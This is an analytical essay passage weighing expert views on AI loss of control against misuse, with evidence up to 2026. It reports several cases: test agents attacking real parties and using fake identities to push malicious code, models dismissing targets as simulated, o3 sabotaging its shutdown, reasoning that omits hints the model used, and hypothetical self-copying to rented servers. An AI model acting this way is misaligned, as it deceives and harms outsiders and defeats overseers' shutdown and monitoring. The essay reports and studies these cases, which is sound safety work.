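Karl von Wendt considers the danger much more urgent. He earned a doctorate on AI in 1988, founded several start-ups and writes novels under the name Karl Olsberg. In an interview published in March 2024, Heil and von Wendt discuss what it would mean for AI to get out of control.

An AI could be uncontrollable without being better than people at everything. Von Wendt thinks that long-term planning combined with a superhuman ability to manipulate people or technical systems might be enough, even if the machine could not fry an egg. This is a good reply to Wahlster's argument from common sense, because a machine that cannot teach a child to ride a bicycle might still be able to talk an employee into giving it a password.

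Von Wendt compares the problem of controlling AI to having a house built. The owner may fail to explain exactly what he wants, the builder benefits from doing as little as possible for the money, and faults may not show up for years. He expects all three difficulties to be worse with AI, which people understand less well than each other and cannot take to court. He adds that the models of early 2024, such as GPT-4, did not yet make and pursue long-term plans.

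He therefore supports a moratorium on general AI until people understand how to control it. He would put the money into specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Criminals might misuse such a system to develop biological weapons, but he sees no danger of it escaping control.

Von Wendt's interviewer, Reinhard Heil, works in technology assessment, the study of how new technologies affect society. Heil rejected the claim that Germany does not take AI risks seriously, citing studies by the German Ethics Council and others, but agreed that uncontrollable AI gets less attention. He also mentioned the suspicion that AI companies like to talk about speculative future risks because this distracts from present ones. Von Wendt understood the distrust of Musk and Altman but wanted people to argue about the evidence instead of the motives. He feared that the critical phase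 could begin before 2030.

One of the experts he cited was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. According to Heil and von Wendt, Bengio expected human-level AI in 20 to 50 years when asked in 2022, and in five to 20 years a year later. In May 2023, a month before Krüger's interview, Bengio and more than 200 other scientists signed an appeal to take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war.

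Stuart Russell also signed it, but he had changed his mind long before. He told an interviewer in January 2026 that the first edition of his textbook, in 1994, already had a chapter on what would happen if AI research succeeded. At the time he thought dangerous systems were very far off and researchers would find ways to make them safe as the risks became visible. During a sabbatical in Paris from 2012 to 2014, he saw that researchers might be finding a route to general AI while nobody knew how to control it. He does not consider himself an AI sceptic, just as an engineer who keeps reactors from exploding is not a sceptic about nuclear power.

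Like Wahlster, Russell doubts that language models alone will lead to general AI, and he thinks the field needs new ideas. He saw a chance of about 25 per cent that these ideas would arrive before the investment bubble bursts. But success worries him more than a crash, because companies would then own machines more powerful than people and have no way to control them. He wants developers to prove first that their systems are safe, and he wants red lines: an AI must never copy itself without permission, pretend to be human or advise terrorists on biological weapons.

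### German academics in 2023 and 2026

Two briefings for journalists show how far opinions differ among German academics. The first, on 1 December 2023, was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Holger Hoos of RWTH Aachen University defined as AI that matches or exceeds people across the whole range of intellectual abilities. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt said that ChatGPT, which had just turned one, still could not blow out a birthday candle, and he did not expect AGI in the foreseeable future, according to Science Media Center Germany's *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023).

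Hoos also thought AGI was a long way off, but he wanted to ban research that aims at it, as Germany bans human cloning. He worried mainly about people, arguing that a machine that could do every job would make inequality much worse and that a few large companies were already developing the technology out of public view. He also saw a present danger in users crediting chatbots with abilities they do not have.

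Jessica Heesen, an ethicist in Tübingen, came closest to Wahlster's wording. In one popular horror story, an AI told to find a remedy for lung cancer kills everyone, because without people there is no lung cancer. Heesen called this completely unrealistic and science fiction. But she said that systems with some autonomy can get out of control, for example through feedback loops, and she treated that as a question of product safety. Wahlster took the same view of autopilots and power stations.

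By the second briefing, on 25 August 2026, AI models had broken out of test environments, and the moderator asked how likely a real loss of control was. In Science Media Center Germany's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026), Jonas Geiping, who leads a research group on AI safety in Tübingen, described what that might look like. A model with internet access might copy itself to a rented server, and its owners would lose control of it. He stressed that this was still hypothetical but called it a question for the coming year.

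Geiping linked the break-outs to the models' growing abilities, because models from six months earlier could not have searched for weaknesses for so long. He also pointed to their training, in which developers reward them for solving very many test tasks. A model trained this way sometimes gives more weight to solving the task than to what its users allow.

Kersting objected when Geiping spoke of the models' motivation, because motivation implies self-interest and some self-awareness. He compared the incidents to a crash test in which a car breaks through the wall and hits a spectator. Everyone would ask about the safety precautions, he said, rather than admire the car's abilities. Geiping replied that the word hardly mattered, since going online was simply an intermediate goal that helped the model solve its task.

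Geiping has the stronger argument, because Bostrom's reasoning depends only on such intermediate goals, not on AI having an inner life. But Kersting was right to ask how well the testers had secured their systems before anyone drew conclusions about the models.

Anne Lauscher, a professor in Hamburg, thought the risk comes from what people use AI models for and what they connect them to, not simply from the models becoming more capable. In her view, nobody would have given a language model internet access and thousands of tools a few years earlier. She expected the models' autonomy to keep growing because companies expect to profit from it. Like Wahlster, she put the responsibility on the people who use AI, but her account also implies that the risk grows as they hand more over to the models.

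The table gives the year in which each person stated the view.

| Who | Loss of control | Misuse | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wahlster (2015–2017) | Science fiction | The main danger | Proofs, explanations, a person who decides |
| Kirchner (2017) | Possible in principle, far off | Lawmakers must prevent it | Education, security standards |
| Dengel (2026) | Singularity a long-term possibility | Does not discuss it | Clear rules, human choice of goals |
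| Hoos (2023) | AGI far off, society unprepared | Worries about secretive companies | Ban research aimed at AGI |
| Kersting (2026) | Models have no motivation | The same skills can produce malware | Public education, neither euphoria nor alarm |
| Geiping (2026) | Hypothetical, but tied to ability | Weapons knowledge is hard to separate from useful biology | More secure test environments |
| Mannino and colleagues (2015) | Even a low probability justifies action | A risk in finance and the military | Safety research, international cooperation |
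| Von Wendt (2024) | Possible before 2030 | Possible even with specialised AI | Moratorium on general AI |
| Russell (2026) | A grave risk if AGI comes before a method of control | No AI advice on biological weapons | Proof of safety first, red lines |

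## The points of disagreement and the evidence up to 2026

Wahlster and his critics disagree about how far machines are from human ability, whether building AI as an assistant keeps it under control, whether explanations and an off switch are enough, and whether misuse is the main danger. In 2015 both sides had to rely mostly on argument. By the end of 2026 there was evidence on all four questions, but little of it was conclusive.

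### How far machines are from human ability

In 2015 Wahlster placed AI below preschool level in everyday abilities, and two years later he doubted that statistical learning could capture the knowledge humanity had built up over thousands of years. If machines are still far behind people, there is time to solve the problem of control later, and he was right to concentrate on dependable software. But there is much less time if they are catching up in the skills needed to attack computers or build better AI, even if they still cannot do everyday tasks such as tying a shoelace.

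METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defines a model's time horizon as how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The best models of early 2025 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizons of public models at up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. A preschool child could not match this, but most of the tasks involve software.

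The trend is more certain than the exact figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated part of the analysis and allowed for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. However, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62. An increase by the same factor can also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which covered 228 tasks and 26 AI models, found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours.

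Models do less well on ordinary work than on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Judgement is also a weak point. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving here too. METR now rates newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas those of a year earlier were clearly below it.

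The difference probably comes from how developers train the models. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward the model for correct ones. Wahlster's claim that machines had hardly any chance with vague problems is now too strong, but he was right about which problems would be hard.

His doubt about accumulated knowledge has held up much less well. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by company staff, turned a human proof of about 15,000 pages into a form that a computer can check. The work took 24 days and uncovered errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. AI has also gone beyond what people already knew. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras,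 2026) reports that on 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades.

Language models learn from what people have written, including textbooks, so they do not have to rediscover Maxwell's equations by experiment as Wahlster had pictured. He came close to this idea in the same speech in Mainz, where he suggested extracting knowledge from text documents, but he wanted to store it in a separate knowledge base and combine that with learning. He was partly right about the combination, because the programs that check AI's proofs are closely related to the deduction systems he recommended in 2015.

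Wahlster also deserves credit for predicting, nine years early, that AI would take over some programming. He assured his Mainz guests that they had heard him correctly, so he evidently expected them to be surprised. In September 2026 Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the code contributions at Anthropic, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). However, Claude writes ordinary code, not the trained networks Wahlster had in mind, engineers direct and review its work, and Anthropic is not a typical employer.

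The same development weakens his case against superintelligence, which Hawking expected to come from machines that improve their own design. Newsroom America mentions a November 2026 METR study which suggests that AI may be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. People still take part in this process, so it is not a runaway one, but it is no longer science fiction.

Wahlster's doubts about machines' physical skills hold up better. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside their training data, though they still made many mistakes. That October, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO, a humanoid household robot that 1X was offering for $20,000. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset steered it through the chores she watched. Robots were then far behind the models that prove theorems, though they have probably improved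 since. This gap fits Wahlster's paradox that hard problems are easy for AI and easy problems are hard.

A robot that could do a day's housework in a strange home without remote help would fully refute the preschool remark, but it would not settle the argument about control. Von Wendt pointed out that a system working through a computer can do great damage without being able to load a dishwasher. The warnings depend more on whether models can choose a promising line of research and pursue it without people. So far, METR's results on judgement suggest that they cannot do this reliably.

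### Whether an assistant stays under control

Wahlster said that his field was building assistants for people, not artificial humans. That describes what designers want. If a system reliably stays in that role, control is mainly a matter of careful engineering and clear responsibility. But a system might also do things nobody wanted while carrying out an ordinary order, and then its designers' good intentions are not enough.

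A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gives the clearest example so far. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents tried to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

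In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that it did so to complete its task. Bostrom had described this kind of intermediate step.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so these were not the versions available to the public. The agents did not break out of their test environment. Their task was itself a hacking exercise, and AISI had not told them to leave real targets alone. In some runs a faulty prompt also made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules, but the same thing happened in runs where the agent had everything it needed. AISI has seen no clear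 sign of such behaviour outside tests and cannot say how likely it is elsewhere.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations to test whether the model attacked because it thought the people were simulated. Mythos 5 did often reason that its targets were not real, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models, although less often.

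It is unclear whether this is improving. In a September assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found no single root cause but found that biased reasoning had declined across its production models, probably because of changes in training. Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 but disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

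If models behave well in tests because they know they are being tested, good results are weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. Only systematic monitoring of real work could then show how often agents go beyond their instructions.

The incident also supports part of Wahlster's position. An assistance system in his sense leaves the decision to a person, and here a person who could say no stopped the malicious code. An agent that can only make proposals cannot do this kind of harm unless somebody accepts one. But the kind of agent he welcomed in 2025 takes many steps by itself, so it is no longer an assistance system in his sense, even if its makers sell it as an assistant.

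### Whether explanations and an off switch are enough

Wahlster's proposed safeguards of questioning a system and switching it off are useful only if the system gives its real reasons and does not resist the shutdown. Bostrom thought a capable machine might resist it.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a colleague looked for conditions under which a machine would want to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot wants to do what is good for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

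Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a well-informed person, that person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. That is 4 more than acting at once. This gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain that its action is good.

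| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to the person | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A robot that is completely certain has no reason to ask for permission, although it may be wrong. Even a slight disadvantage to waiting would then be a reason to act without permission.

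People also make mistakes. If the robot is 90 per cent sure and the person decides wrongly one time in five, deferring is worth 7 and acting at once is worth 8. With these payoffs, deferring is better only if the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be wrong itself. Wahlster wanted the doctor to make the final decision because the doctor is legally liable, but in the game, liability gives the robot no reason to wait.

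The game shows that a machine can have a reason to accept an off switch, but it does not show that today's models have one, because developers do not build them to be uncertain about human wishes in the way the game assumes. In 2025 the research group Palisade Research gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, and occasionally did so even when the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. This was a laboratory test of a model that is now old, and the researchers could still have cut the power. Still, the result means that engineers have to test an off switch as well as install it, whereas Wahlster's example of the autopilot might suggest that installing it is enough.

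A model's explanation can also sound plausible but leave out the real reason for its answer. Modern models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which looks like the explanation component Wahlster asked for. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent.

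Both models are now old, but the problem persists. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that the invalid justifications they found in 2026 could make models harder to monitor. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

This is a serious problem for Wahlster's rule for the nuclear control room, because a clear but false explanation would satisfy the operator. The operator is better protected if he can check the reasons independently, for example by reading the reactor pressure from another instrument. A mathematical proof is the ideal case, because if a checker accepts it, it does not matter how the machine found it. Few decisions in medicine or industry can be checked so exactly. To trust the explanations themselves, researchers would need a reliable way to compare them with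 what happens inside the model.

### Whether misuse is the main danger

Good evidence supports Wahlster's view that misuse is the main danger. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were of familiar kinds but faster, cheaper and more persistent, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

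These attacks happened in the real world, while most evidence on loss of control comes from tests, so misuse is the larger danger by number of incidents. But the number of incidents cannot show which danger is greater in the long run, because Hawking and Bostrom warned of a single event that would leave no second chance. Anyone who accepts the argument of Mannino and colleagues will also give weight to a disaster that has never happened, although nobody knows how much weight it should get.

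Wahlster also considered superintelligence a less useful subject for public debate. If attention to a distant danger takes attention away from present ones, the warnings do some harm even if they are correct. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments that tested for this effect with more than 10,000 people. Participants who read about catastrophic risks worried more about them, but did not worry less about present harms such as bias and misinformation. These results concern public opinion, and a ministry with a fixed research budget may still have to choose between distant and present dangers.

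In practice the two dangers overlap a good deal. AISI was measuring how much its models could help a human attacker when it discovered what they would do on their own. Both dangers involve the same skills, and some defences work against both. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code did not need to know whether a criminal or an unsupervised agent had sent it. AISI therefore recommends ordinary security practice against both.

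Other measures help with only one of the two problems. Wahlster mentioned a program that DFKI had presented the week before his Mainz speech, which recognises old pictures reused as evidence for false stories. It is useful against propagandists but would not stop an agent that exceeds its orders. Restricting who may use a powerful model keeps criminals away from it, but the developer's own staff still run it, and AISI warns that capable agents used in internal research can cause harm when they go beyond what people have authorised.
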